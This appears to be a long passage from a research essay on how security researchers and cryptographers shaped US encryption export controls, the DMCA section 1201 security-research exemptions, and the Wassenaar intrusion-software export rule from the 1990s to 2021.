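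Foreign programmers were writing the software that Americans could not export. Eric Young in Australia wrote SSLeay, a free implementation of SSL that later grew into OpenSSL, which much of the web uses. A George Washington University survey in June 1999 found that more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or distributed encryption products, which were on average comparable in quality to American ones. Customers abroad could therefore switch to foreign products, which Hirschman called exit. Free software made this easy, because Americans could export an operating system without encryption and foreign programmers could add the encryption.

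### From munitions to the rule of January 2000

The policy changed in steps, and the early ones came with conditions. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, concluded that wider use of encryption did more good than harm and recommended that DES products be easy to export. Thirteen of the sixteen panel members had received security clearances, many were former officials, and opponents of the controls had expected them to back the administration.

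In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced a policy that he called broadly consistent with the report. An executive order moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. But firms could export 56-bit products only for two years, and only if they promised to develop key recovery, the officials' new term for escrow. The Justice Department gained a vote on export policy, and licensing staff moved from State to Commerce. Commerce did not have to consider whether foreign products were available.

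The administration dropped the key-recovery condition in September 1998. That December it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls, to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. Many European governments lost enthusiasm for these controls after reports that an American-led surveillance network, Echelon, was intercepting commercial communications.

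On 16 September 1999, with the SAFE bill heading for the House floor, the White House announced that it would lift nearly all limits on key length. Companies, privacy groups and internet advocates criticised the draft rules, and the Commerce Department loosened them further before issuing the final version on 14 January 2000. Firms could now sell retail products of any strength to almost anyone. The government still controlled

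- exports to seven countries it listed as sponsors of terrorism;
- new products, which needed a one-time technical review, supposed to take no more than 30 days;
- many sales of non-retail products to foreign governments, including products that protect large communications networks;
- source code posted online, of which the publisher had to notify the government.

Exporters also had to report many sales of products with keys longer than 64 bits. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption trade among its members and close partners, and within weeks the Clinton administration stopped distinguishing between government and private buyers for 23 countries.

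### Why the government gave way

Diffie and Landau treat the internet as the main reason the controls were relaxed, because it created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore and made information harder to confine. They also point to free software, the court cases, the military's wish to buy cheap commercial products with good security, and Gore's need for Silicon Valley's support in his run for president. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, stress the end of the Cold War, globalisation and the growth of computing, but they rely heavily on Diffie and Landau, so their account is not independent. Kehl and colleagues give more credit to organised campaigning and insist that the outcome was not inevitable.

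Judging by the dates, commerce was probably the main cause of the relaxation. The cryptographers and the National Research Council had both published by the summer of 1996, and the experts' case was essentially complete, but the administration took three more years to accept it. In those years online trade grew, foreign products multiplied and a majority of the House cosponsored the SAFE bill. Diffie and Landau read the September 1999 announcement as a way to avoid a statute that would have taken control away from the executive. The bill's sponsors did not have the votes to override a veto, so officials could probably have held out longer, though this would have done political damage, particularly to Gore.

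It is harder to assess how much the threat from the courts influenced the government. When the White House made its announcement, the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Bernstein had not yet been withdrawn, and the panel had refused to separate source code from the rest of the encryption rules. The government changed the rules twice while his case was pending, once just before Judge Patel's first ruling against the licensing system and again before the rehearing. The second change spared the government a possible loss at the Supreme Court. The timing is consistent with an effort to avoid a precedent, but officials never publicly said that this was their reason.

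The contents of the 2000 rule are better evidence of who influenced what than its date. The rule lifted most restrictions on exporting retail products, which mattered most to software companies, but kept controls on network equipment and exports to foreign governments, which mattered most to the NSA. The provision for source code mattered most to researchers and free-software programmers, who had no product to sell and no customer to name on a licence form. The Congressional Research Service records that the Commerce Department widened this provision after critics objected to the draft. This is the best evidence in the episode that a professional community changed policy, though it concerns only one clause of the rule. Without the companies' influence, the researchers would probably have had to wait for a court ruling to get even that provision.

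### Disputes since 2015

In 2014 Apple and Google announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default, and the FBI's director, James Comey, urged Congress to guarantee the police access. In July 2015 fifteen security researchers, including Abelson, Blaze, Diffie, Landau and Rivest, responded with *Keys Under Doormats*, which updated the 1997 paper on key recovery. They argued that the problems with guaranteed access had grown since 1997, because good systems now discarded each session's key and because a company selling worldwide would have to decide which governments could demand access.

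In October 2015 the Obama administration decided not to seek a law requiring companies to give investigators access to encrypted data. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but dropped the case after someone else opened the phone. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* opens with this dispute. No appeals court ruled on whether the government could compel Apple to help.

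In Europe the dispute has been about scanning messages. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material. Encrypted services would have to check messages on the user's phone before encrypting them. Hundreds of researchers signed open letters against the plan in 2023, 2024 and 2025. They argued that scanning on the phone defeats the purpose of encryption, and that detection software makes too many mistakes to use on everyone. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand would wrongly flag a million in every billion harmless images it scanned.

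The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, from scanning. In October 2025, Germany declined to support compulsory scanning, which left its supporters without enough votes. National governments dropped compulsory scanning from their own position the next month but kept voluntary scanning by companies. Parliament and the governments then had to negotiate a final law.

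## Exemptions for security research in US copyright law, 1998 to 2024

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, during the dispute over encryption exports. Section 1201 bans breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works such as films, music and books. Copyright protects software too, so the ban also covers the locks on programs that run cars, pacemakers and voting machines. A researcher who breaks such a lock to look for security flaws can violate section 1201 without infringing anyone's copyright.

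### What section 1201 bans

Since October 2000, US copyright law has banned decrypting, bypassing or disabling an access control without the copyright owner's authority. A separate provision bans making or supplying products or services designed mainly for that purpose (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*).

Someone injured by a violation can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss, so a researcher who unlocked 100 devices could owe up to $250,000. Wilful violation for commercial or private gain is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

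According to a U.S. Copyright Office report, legislators worried that the ban could discourage encryption research, and they wrote exceptions into the law. One covers research on encryption that protects copyrighted works. The researcher must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully, made a good-faith effort to get permission, and broken no other law. A court would then weigh how she published her findings, whether she told the copyright owner about them, and whether she had a job or training in the field.

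The exception for security testing requires permission from the computer's owner or operator. A court would also consider whether the researcher used the findings "solely" to protect that owner or operator, or gave them directly to the developer.

These terms suited a consultant hired to test a company's network, but they poorly suited an independent researcher who buys a product, finds a flaw and publishes a warning. Such a researcher would learn how a court weighed the factors only after being sued. Harley Geiger, policy director at the security company Rapid7, told CyberScoop that the permission requirement was "incredibly burdensome on good faith researchers". The Copyright Office came to a similar view in a 2017 study, advising Congress in a passage that Techdirt quoted to consider easing the requirement and clarifying or dropping the list of factors. Congress left both exceptions unchanged.

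### Felten and Sklyarov

In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a music-industry project, invited the public to try to break the protections it was considering for digital music. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, took part with colleagues and wrote a paper about the results. On 9 April 2001 the Recording Industry Association of America sent him a warning letter (Oppenheim, 2001, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*), which also went to Princeton officials and to the Navy organiser of the conference where he planned to present the paper.

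On 26 April 2001, Felten told the conference that he and his co-authors were withdrawing their paper (Felten 2001). Its reviewers had recommended it enthusiastically, but the recording association, the SDMI Foundation and the company Verance had threatened to sue. The DMCA forbids courts to impose a prior restraint on speech, so a judge probably could not have blocked publication. But a lawsuit for damages would have been expensive to fight, even for authors who expected to win.

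The researchers sued, with the EFF's help. Linux Today's *EFF, Edward Felten Launch Case Challenging the DMCA* lists the computing association USENIX and researchers from Princeton and Rice universities as plaintiffs. Another conference accepted an improved version of the paper, according to the EFF's brief. A federal court in New Jersey dismissed the case in November 2001. The EFF's archive page *Felten v RIAA* records that the researchers decided not to appeal, citing assurances from the government, the industry and the court that nobody would repeat the threats. The researchers had won the freedom to publish their own work, but the case set no precedent that others could rely on.

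The FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a 26-year-old Russian programmer, on 16 July 2001, just after he spoke at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, according to a later account from his employer, ElcomSoft (Koksharova, 2020, *Defending Americans' Right to Decrypt*). ElcomSoft sold a $99 program that bypassed the protection on Adobe's e-books. Complaints from Adobe prompted the arrest, according to Publishers Weekly's *Jury Acquits Elcomsoft in E-Book Hack Case* (2002).

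Protests under the slogan "Free Dmitry" began the next day, along with a boycott of Adobe, according to WordDisk's *United States v. Elcom Ltd*. Protesters argued that Sklyarov had broken no law at the conference and that his work was legal in Russia. Orlowski (2002) reported that Adobe then urged prosecutors not to pursue the case, but they went ahead. In December 2001 they dropped the charges against Sklyarov in return for his testimony, according to Hoppin's *Feds Drop Case Against Russian* (2001). A year later a jury acquitted ElcomSoft on every count. Jurors thought the government had not proved that the company broke the law wilfully, according to E-Commerce Times' *Russian Firm Acquitted in Landmark DMCA Case*.

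Adobe risked losing customers to a boycott and withdrew its support for the prosecution a week after Dmitry Sklyarov's arrest in 2001. The Justice Department faced no such risk and continued the case. The jury acquitted ElcomSoft because it was not convinced that the company had meant to break the law, so the verdict left the DMCA's ban on circumvention tools in place.

### The three-yearly rulemaking

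Congress had also provided for the Librarian of Congress to decide every three years which classes of work to exempt from the ban on circumvention. The 2015 round took 13 months, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2015) records each step.

1. **Petitions.** The Copyright Office invited proposals in September 2014 and received 44.
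2. **Proposed classes.** In December it grouped them into 27 classes, each covering certain works and uses. It turned away three petitions that sought to unlock unspecified works for any personal use.
3. **Comments and replies.** Supporters filed their evidence, opponents answered, and supporters replied.
4. **Hearings.** Officials heard 63 witnesses over seven days in Los Angeles and Washington, then sent some of them further questions.
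5. **Advice.** The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, gave its view of each proposal in September 2015.
6. **Recommendation.** The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, sent her conclusions to the Librarian on 8 October.
7. **Rule.** The Librarian adopted them in full, and the rule took effect on 28 October.

People who want an exemption must show that their use probably doesn't infringe copyright, and that the ban is harming that use or is likely to within three years. The Register also considers five factors, including the effect on research and on the market for the work. The last factor is anything else the Librarian thinks appropriate, which lets opponents raise issues such as road safety or air pollution.

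The number of comments has little effect on the outcome. The Copyright Office received nearly 40,000 in the 2015 round, most of them short statements with no evidence, but researchers won considerably more in the next round, when it received only 181.

An exemption lasts three years because the law ties it to conditions in that period. Until 2018, supporters had to prove their case from scratch for each renewal, even if nobody objected. They can now sign a declaration that nothing important has changed, and anyone who opposes renewal must bring evidence. The declaration can renew only the existing wording, so a broader exemption still requires the full procedure.

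The Librarian of Congress cannot exempt tools, so a researcher with an exemption is allowed to bypass an access control but could still violate the law by giving others the program she used.

### From music CDs to almost any device

The law requires each exemption to cover "a particular class of works". This made it hard to exempt security researchers alone, since a researcher and a pirate may break the same digital lock on the same program. In 2006 the Register of Copyrights decided that the Copyright Office could narrow a class by the use or the user, and all the security exemptions depend on this reading.

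The 2006 exemption covered music CDs whose copy protection created security flaws. Sony BMG had sold discs that secretly installed software on customers' computers and left them open to attack. In 2010 the Librarian exempted security testing of video games on personal computers. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist who had worked on the Sony discs with Felten, had asked for a broader exemption that included books, recordings and films, and had proposed one limited to games as an alternative. The 2010 text, which Tom's Hardware's *It's Now Legal to Crack Your PC Games* reproduces, required researchers to use their findings "primarily" to promote the security of a computer's owner or operator, a looser condition than "solely" in the 1998 exception. The 2012 rule contained no exemption for security research.

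| Rule | What researchers could unlock | Conditions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Music CDs with insecure copy protection | Good-faith testing only |
| 2010 | Video games on personal computers | Findings used "primarily" for security |
| 2015 | Consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles, implantable medical devices not used by patients | "Controlled environment"; must "not violate any applicable law"; 12-month delay except for voting machines |
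| 2018 | Any lawfully acquired device, and other systems with their owner's or operator's permission | "Environment designed to avoid any harm"; no delay |
| 2021 | Same as 2018 | Exemption "is not a safe harbor" from other laws, but breaking one no longer forfeits it |

### The objections in 2015

Academic researchers, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a coalition of patients and researchers petitioned for the 2015 exemption. Opponents included General Motors, John Deere and trade groups for medical devices and software. One of these groups, the Business Software Alliance, had hired cryptographers in 1996 to make the case for longer encryption keys, but it opposed the security researchers, whose work could embarrass its members.

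Opponents argued that the researchers had not shown their work to be non-infringing. The Register thought it was probably fair use, which allows some copying without permission for purposes such as research and criticism. Opponents also called the exemption unnecessary because the 1998 exceptions existed and manufacturers often authorised independent testing. The Register answered that those exceptions were too limited and that locks had hindered legitimate research.

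Manufacturers wanted researchers to report flaws to them first, so that they had time to fix them. The Register favoured responsible disclosure but did not write a rule for it, because opinion on the right standard was sharply divided. Instead, she required researchers to use their findings primarily to improve security.

Safety was the most influential objection. Manufacturers warned that criminals could use published research to attack cars and medical devices, and the Transportation Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration all had strong reservations. The NTIA supported an exemption for every kind of computer program and thought other laws could deal with the dangers. The Register chose a narrower exemption that left out systems such as nuclear plants and air traffic control and required research to take place in a controlled setting. She also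 delayed most of the three-year exemption for twelve months so that other agencies could respond. The exemption for voting machines took effect at once because nobody had offered a reason to wait.

### The changes of 2018 and 2021

Felten and Halderman asked the Office to widen the exemption in the next round. A law clinic at the University of Colorado represented them and worked with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, according to TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*. Researchers contested six limits in all:

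- the list of permitted devices;
- the requirement that the device be lawfully acquired;
- the requirement that security research be the sole purpose of access;
- the controlled environment;
- the restrictions on how researchers could use their findings;
- the condition that they break no other law.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2018) describes a dispute over limits on the exemption for security research. Opponents of removing the limits thought researchers were interpreting them unreasonably, and warned that removing them would endanger public safety and national security. After the hearings, the Justice Department's computer-crime section sent an unsolicited letter supporting many of the proposed changes.

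The Acting Register dropped the list of devices. She wrote that the new record, unlike the one from 2015, contained many examples of research that the list had prevented. She also removed the word "controlled", which researchers had found ambiguous. Rapid7 (2018) took this to allow tests in "live" environments if they were safe, though disabling a car on a highway would still be prohibited. She kept the other four limits because researchers had not shown that those limits did any harm.

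The main gain in 2021 was the removal of the condition that researchers comply with other laws. Under that condition, a researcher who broke another law, even one unrelated to copyright, lost the exemption and faced DMCA penalties on top of any others. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2021) replaced the condition with a reminder that other laws still apply. Six parties opposed at least some of the proposed changes and argued that the existing exemption was working well enough.

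The Register refused to loosen the limits on access and use, again for lack of specific evidence, and kept the requirement that devices be lawfully acquired. Petitioners had also asked her to name privacy research in the text, but she thought the exemption already covered it. The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2024 but refused a request to cover AI model research that the Office considered outside section 1201, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

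### Green v. Department of Justice

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had petitioned for the 2015 exemption. In July 2016, during the twelve-month delay, the EFF sued on behalf of Green and the inventor Andrew "bunnie" Huang to have section 1201 struck down. Green wanted to publish a book containing code for getting around digital locks, and Huang wanted to distribute a video device and its code. They argued that the law suppressed fair use and that the rulemaking was a prior restraint on speech.

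The twelve-month delay ended that October, on a date the 2015 rule had set nine months before anyone sued. SC Magazine presented the new exemption as following the lawsuit, which was true only in the sense that it came later.

The courts took eight years to decide the case. In 2019 Judge Emmet Sullivan dismissed the claim that section 1201 was unconstitutional in general, but let Green and Huang continue to argue that it was unconstitutional as applied to them. The federal appeals court in Washington refused them an injunction in December 2022. According to the Free State Foundation (2022), a think tank that supports strong copyright, the court found that Green faced no credible threat of prosecution because the government had conceded that his plans would not violate the DMCA.

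In August 2024 the appeals court rejected the general challenge as well. According to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA*, it held that section 1201 regulates conduct, not speech, and that the Librarian's power to grant exemptions does not violate the First Amendment. The Association of American Publishers, which had filed a brief supporting the government, said the court had compared the ban on circumvention to a law against trespass. The judges in Daniel Bernstein's case in 1999 had seen the export rules as officials licensing the publication of code, whereas this court saw section 1201 as a rule about breaking locks that affected speech only incidentally.

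Green's result was roughly the same as Felten's in 2002 and Bernstein's in 2000. Officials accepted that he could do what he planned, but the law stayed in place for everyone else.

### How much the researchers changed

By 2021, officials had removed or loosened three of the six limits on the exemption that researchers had contested in 2018. The requirements about lawful acquisition, sole purpose and use of findings remained.

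The reasons officials gave in the rules are good evidence that they used the researchers' arguments. In 2015 the Register of Copyrights limited the exemption to consumer products, vehicles and medical implants because the petitions had concentrated on those. In 2018 researchers returned with examples of other work they could not do, and the Register cited those examples as a reason for removing that limit. No official left a comparable account of why the government relaxed the encryption controls.

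It is unclear how much researchers would have won without the Justice Department. In 2018 it supported dropping the restriction to consumer devices and asked for a clearer "controlled environment" condition. It preferred to keep the words "lawfully acquired" and wanted to keep the rule's reference to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. The outcome was consistent with its advice on all four points. In 2021 it supported replacing the condition about other laws, and the Register replaced it. The NTIA had recommended a broad exemption since 2015, but the Register repeatedly adopted less than it recommended.

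The Justice Department's support probably counted for more because it prosecutes computer crime. A carmaker's warning about hackers was less persuasive if federal prosecutors weren't worried. Rapid7 (2021), which had campaigned for the change, concluded that it would probably have failed without the department's support. This is fairly strong evidence, because Rapid7 had reason to claim the credit for itself. But the department was responding to a petition that researchers had written, and its 2018 letter arrived after they had filed their evidence and testified.

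Without the researchers, there would probably have been no exemption to widen. Security firms such as Rapid7 helped them, but the carmakers, device manufacturers and software companies with most at stake opposed them. The researchers' contribution is therefore easier to identify than that of the cryptographers in the export dispute, where the software industry wanted much the same thing as they did. The procedure was slow, though, and seventeen years passed between the threat to Felten and an exemption that covered devices in general.

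Neither the rulemaking nor the lawsuit loosened the ban on tools. A researcher who wants to share the program she used to break a digital lock must still rely on the narrow exceptions enacted in 1998.

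## Security researchers and the export rule on intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

In May 2015, while security researchers were waiting for the Copyright Office to decide on their exemption, the Commerce Department proposed to require export licences for many of their tools and some of their knowledge. Researchers fought this rule from a stronger position than Edward Felten had held in 2001, because many now worked for software companies or advised officials. About a year later, two security experts were helping American diplomats renegotiate the international agreement behind the rule.

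### How hackers became security researchers

Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), used dozens of interviews and a large archive to study how hackers of the 1990s, whom the press mostly treated as criminals, became trusted experts. They attribute the change to hackers publishing the flaws they found and improving their image through stunts, press coverage and the labels "white hat" and "black hat", which marked who was willing to work within the law.

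Much of the publishing happened on Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in November 1993. The established source of warnings, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, tended to issue vague advisories. On Bugtraq anyone could post the details of security flaws, and people with NASA addresses discussed them with underground hackers. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, argued that administrators needed the details to protect their systems. Opponents thought it helped attackers and amounted to extorting software companies.

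*From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman's abridged version of the study, describes hackers' campaign against Microsoft. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted password data from Windows NT, and Microsoft denied that the tool revealed a security flaw. Hackers kept publishing flaws in Microsoft's products. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's "highest priority", and Microsoft later hired some of its former critics.

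On 19 May 1998 seven members of the L0pht, a hacker group from the Boston area, testified to senators under names such as Mudge, Kingpin and Space Rogue. The hearing record, *Weak Computer Security in Government* (U.S. Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 1998), shows Mudge confirming that the group could make the internet unusable across the country within 30 minutes. Space Rogue recalled in Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025) that the flaw Mudge included in the testimony had been disclosed before the hearing. Mudge asked Congress to make companies liable for insecure products and to lift the limits on encryption exports. He also hoped for "an ongoing dialogue" between government and hackers.

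Companies started paying for reports of flaws in 1995, when Netscape offered the first bug bounty. Katie Moussouris created Microsoft's first reward programme, according to the security firm Pindrop, and co-edited the international standard on how companies should handle reports from outsiders. She then became chief policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations. In 2016 the Defense Department hired HackerOne for Hack the Pentagon, which paid outsiders to find flaws in the department's public websites. *The platformization of cybersecurity* cites research arguing that such firms effectively turn researchers into gig workers. A bounty gives permission to test only the sponsor's own systems, so it could not help a researcher whose report needed an export licence.

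### The 2013 control

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had coordinated the limits on encryption, had 41 member states in 2013. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and all of them must consent to any change. But they cannot veto each other's exports, and Ruohonen and Kimppa stress that each state decides how to apply the lists. A single government could therefore block a correction to a badly drafted control, but the United States could delay applying the control.

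After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives of the fallen regimes showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance systems. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how Privacy International and other groups pressed the British government to act. In December 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control exports of equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale and of tools connected with "intrusion software", such as the spyware that the companies Hacking Team and Gamma sold to governments.

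Under the members' definition, intrusion software is a program built or altered specifically to escape monitoring tools or get past a device's protections, which also does one of two things:

- it extracts data from the device, or changes data on it;
- it changes "the standard execution path of a program" so that the program runs instructions from outside.

The controls covered the systems and programs used to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical know-how ("technology") needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. Selling a government Hacking Team's control console would require a licence, but a researcher could still send a colleague a sample of the spyware. Just Security warned soon afterwards that it would be hard to write national rules that covered spyware without also covering self-updating programs and information about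 vulnerabilities.

### The American proposal

On 20 May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that handles export licences, proposed an American version. The text in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* was stricter than the agreement required. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, and almost the only exception was for exports on behalf of the US government. Mass-market software would lose its usual exemption. Officials would presume against licensing anything with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". (A rootkit hides an intruder's control of a computer, and a zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

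The Bureau confirmed that the rule covered penetration testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weaknesses. It promised favourable treatment for American firms' subsidiaries in most countries and expected to issue broad licences. It also admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked whether it would harm legitimate research.

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in software that a German company sells for controlling power stations. She wants to send the company three things:

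1. **A description of the flaw and its cause.** She would need no licence.
2. **A short program that exploits the flaw, as proof.** She would need no licence, because the rule did not control intrusion software itself.
3. **Notes on making the exploit work reliably despite the protections on customers' computers.** The notes count as technology for developing intrusion software, so she would need a licence unless she intended them to be published.

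These answers follow the Bureau's guidance, which Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, reprinted in his comment on the rule. The German company might ask her to keep the notes private because power stations take years to update their software. She would then have to apply for a licence. She could send the first two items at once, so commenters who warned that researchers could not alert foreign companies at all without a licence were overstating the problem. But the rule would have made it easier for her to publish instructions for attacking the power stations than to send them only to the company that could fix the software.

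Bratus explained that the third item matters because a company that receives only the exploit often blocks that one program and leaves the underlying flaw in place. Its engineers would also have to work out for themselves what the researcher already knew.

### The comments of July 2015

The comment period closed on 20 July. The Federal Register count was 264 comments, though the Bureau later wrote of "almost 300". They came from security firms such as Symantec and FireEye, from Google and other technology companies, and from academics, independent researchers and civil-liberties groups. Banks and energy companies also objected. In his comment, Bratus went through the Bureau's guidance answer by answer.

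Bratus argued that the definition of intrusion software described nearly every proof that a flaw is real. The usual demonstration on Windows makes the vulnerable program open the calculator, which means changing its execution path to run outside instructions. The definition also requires the software to evade monitoring or defeat protections, so a demonstration on an unprotected machine would fall outside it. Bratus answered that companies give low priority to flaws that existing protections already block, so the rule would have restricted the reports they most need.

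His second objection was that defenders also build tools that "communicate with" intrusion software. Antivirus companies run captured viruses in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, to see what they do. Teachers write deliberately insecure programs for students to attack. Cisco had released a tool that broke into the TeslaCrypt ransomware to recover victims' files. The software for delivering such a tool would apparently need a licence.

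Third, as under the encryption rules, sharing controlled know-how with a foreigner in the United States would have counted as an export. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign, and he could not rely on the exemption for published research because much of his work with companies was under confidentiality agreements. An American company would also have needed a licence to send its own penetration testing product to a subsidiary abroad, and might have lost days or weeks waiting for it while attackers were already using a newly announced flaw.

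He also objected to making licences depend on the term "zero-day", which has no fixed meaning. A flaw may be new to a victim but familiar to specialists, so an exporter could not reliably tell which rule applied.

Some opponents of the rule had a commercial interest. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) notes that many people on the offensive side of the industry simply wanted to keep developing and selling hacking tools. It considers the danger to vulnerability disclosure a more serious objection, though one less prominent in the debate.

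### The groups that wanted a narrower rule

Human-rights groups faced a harder choice, because they had campaigned for controls on spyware and also depended on security researchers to find it. In a joint comment, Anderson (2015), in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, Human Rights Watch, Access, the EFF and two other groups asked for a rule that kept to its original purpose. Their proposals included

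- restoring the exemption for mass-market software;
- giving broad licences for penetration testing tools sold to customers outside government;
- controlling know-how only when it went to governments, or for military or police use.

They reasoned that spyware companies sell expensive products to a few governments and provide support after the sale, whereas ordinary security tools are widely available. They concluded that regulators could identify the dangerous trade more easily by its customers than by its code. Documents leaked from Hacking Team that month supported their argument by showing sales to Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and other countries. The leak also showed the limits of an American rule, since Hacking Team was an Italian company.

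The EFF lawyer Nate Cardozo told Threatpost, in *Unusual Re-Do of US Wassenaar Rules Applauded*, that he thought the Bureau's focus on zero-day flaws was mistaken because spyware companies relied mainly on old exploits and on tricking their victims.

### From withdrawal to renegotiation

On 29 July 2015, nine days after comments closed, a Commerce Department spokesman said that officials would withdraw the first draft of the rule and write a second (The Washington Times, 2015). Collin Anderson, the independent researcher behind the joint comment, had expected this and saw the first draft as a way to gather information. An export lawyer said in The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar 'cyberweapons' agreement under Trump* that the department had usually adopted Wassenaar's wording "without much debate or fanfare".

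Rewriting the rule could not fix the definition, which came from the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2015, 125 members of Congress from both parties wrote to the President's National Security Advisor about the rule. Two House subcommittees held a hearing the next month, recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2017). The witnesses from outside government came from Symantec, VMware, Microsoft and a trade association, and no independent researcher testified.

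On 1 March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry groups that the United States would not apply the 2013 control and would ask the other members to delete it. SC Magazine's *Executive branch concedes Wassenaar Arrangement must be renegotiated, not revised* quotes Moussouris calling this "a complete reversal by the State Department".

The government then took outside experts to the talks in Vienna. National Journal (2016) lists delegates from the State, Commerce and Homeland Security departments and from two companies, VMware and Luta Security, the consultancy Moussouris founded. Moussouris writes in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that she and VMware's Iain Mulholland attended the technical meetings from June 2016 but did not represent any government department. Their job was to point out the wording's practical effects.

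The first attempt failed in December 2016, when the members agreed only to minor changes. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that more than half of them belonged to the European Union. The EU had adopted the 2013 text in 2014, and according to Moussouris every Wassenaar member except the United States had already put it into national law. These governments had less reason to reopen the text.

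The delegation returned in 2017 with a narrower request. Moussouris told CyberScoop (*The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy*) that 90% of the work was negotiating definitions, because countries disagreed even on whether "technology" includes software. The Americans wanted exemptions that depended on what the tool or information was used for. Arms-control officials dislike such exemptions because exporters can easily get around them. The delegation argued from real cases, and Moussouris's main example was WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread around the world in May 2017. Defenders in many countries had to exchange the attackers' code within hours, and she thought no licensing system could have kept up.

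In December 2017 the members agreed to three main changes:

1. **Tools.** The control on tools now covered "command and control" of intrusion software, where it had covered operating or communicating with it.
2. **Know-how.** The controls on technology would "not apply to" vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
3. **Updates.** Software that only provides authorised updates and upgrades was exempt.

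The new definition of vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, those "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation" (quoted in Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019, *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*). The Boston researcher could now send her German company all three items, including the private notes, without a licence under this control.

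### The 2021 rule

The United States did not apply the 2017 changes for more than four years. The Bureau of Industry and Security published *Information Security Controls* (2021) that October, then delayed its effective date from 19 January to 7 March 2022. The rule adopted the changes and added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets people export controlled tools to most places without applying for a licence.

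| | 2015 proposal | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tools controlled | For "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For its "generation, command and control, or delivery" |
| Private know-how for developing intrusion software | Controlled | Controlled, except for vulnerability disclosure and incident response |
| Where exporters need a licence | Every country except Canada | Embargoed countries; governments in countries of concern; some private customers in the most sensitive of these |

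The definition of intrusion software did not change. Exporters still need a licence to sell a penetration testing platform to a Chinese ministry, for example, and they cannot use the exception if they have reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without permission. The exemption for know-how applies to any recipient, but the licence exception does not let exporters send controlled tools to a restricted government just because the tools are for disclosing a flaw.

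The Bureau expected little effect on trade. Of 980 shipments in 2020 under the existing categories that the rule changed, 120 went to countries where the exception would not apply. Those made up about 12% of the shipments but under 5% of the total value. The Bureau had no comparable figures for the new categories, which include the tools researchers had worried about most.

### Who influenced the outcome

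The 2021 rule is unusually direct evidence that the comments had an effect. In it, the Bureau says it went back to Wassenaar because of three main objections from 2015: that the control was too broad, that it burdened legitimate transactions with licence requirements, and that it could cripple research. The narrower wording on tools addresses the first objection, the licence exception addresses the second, and the exemption for disclosure addresses the third.

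The researchers' influence is hard to separate from that of the companies. Symantec, Google and Microsoft also opposed the rule, and companies supplied the outside witnesses when Congress was putting pressure on the administration. The companies probably contributed at least as much as the researchers to the decision to renegotiate. The researchers' influence is clearer in what the negotiators agreed. The negotiators kept the definition of intrusion software, which had been Symantec's main complaint, but added exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response, the two subjects on which Moussouris and Mulholland had joined the delegation to advise.

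Most accounts of the negotiation come from Moussouris, who had reason to stress her own part. Both experts also had business interests in the field. But Symantec's director of government affairs credited the research community too, even though the result fell short of what his company wanted. The case fits Haas's idea of an epistemic community well, since officials brought in outside experts and then adopted distinctions they had drawn.

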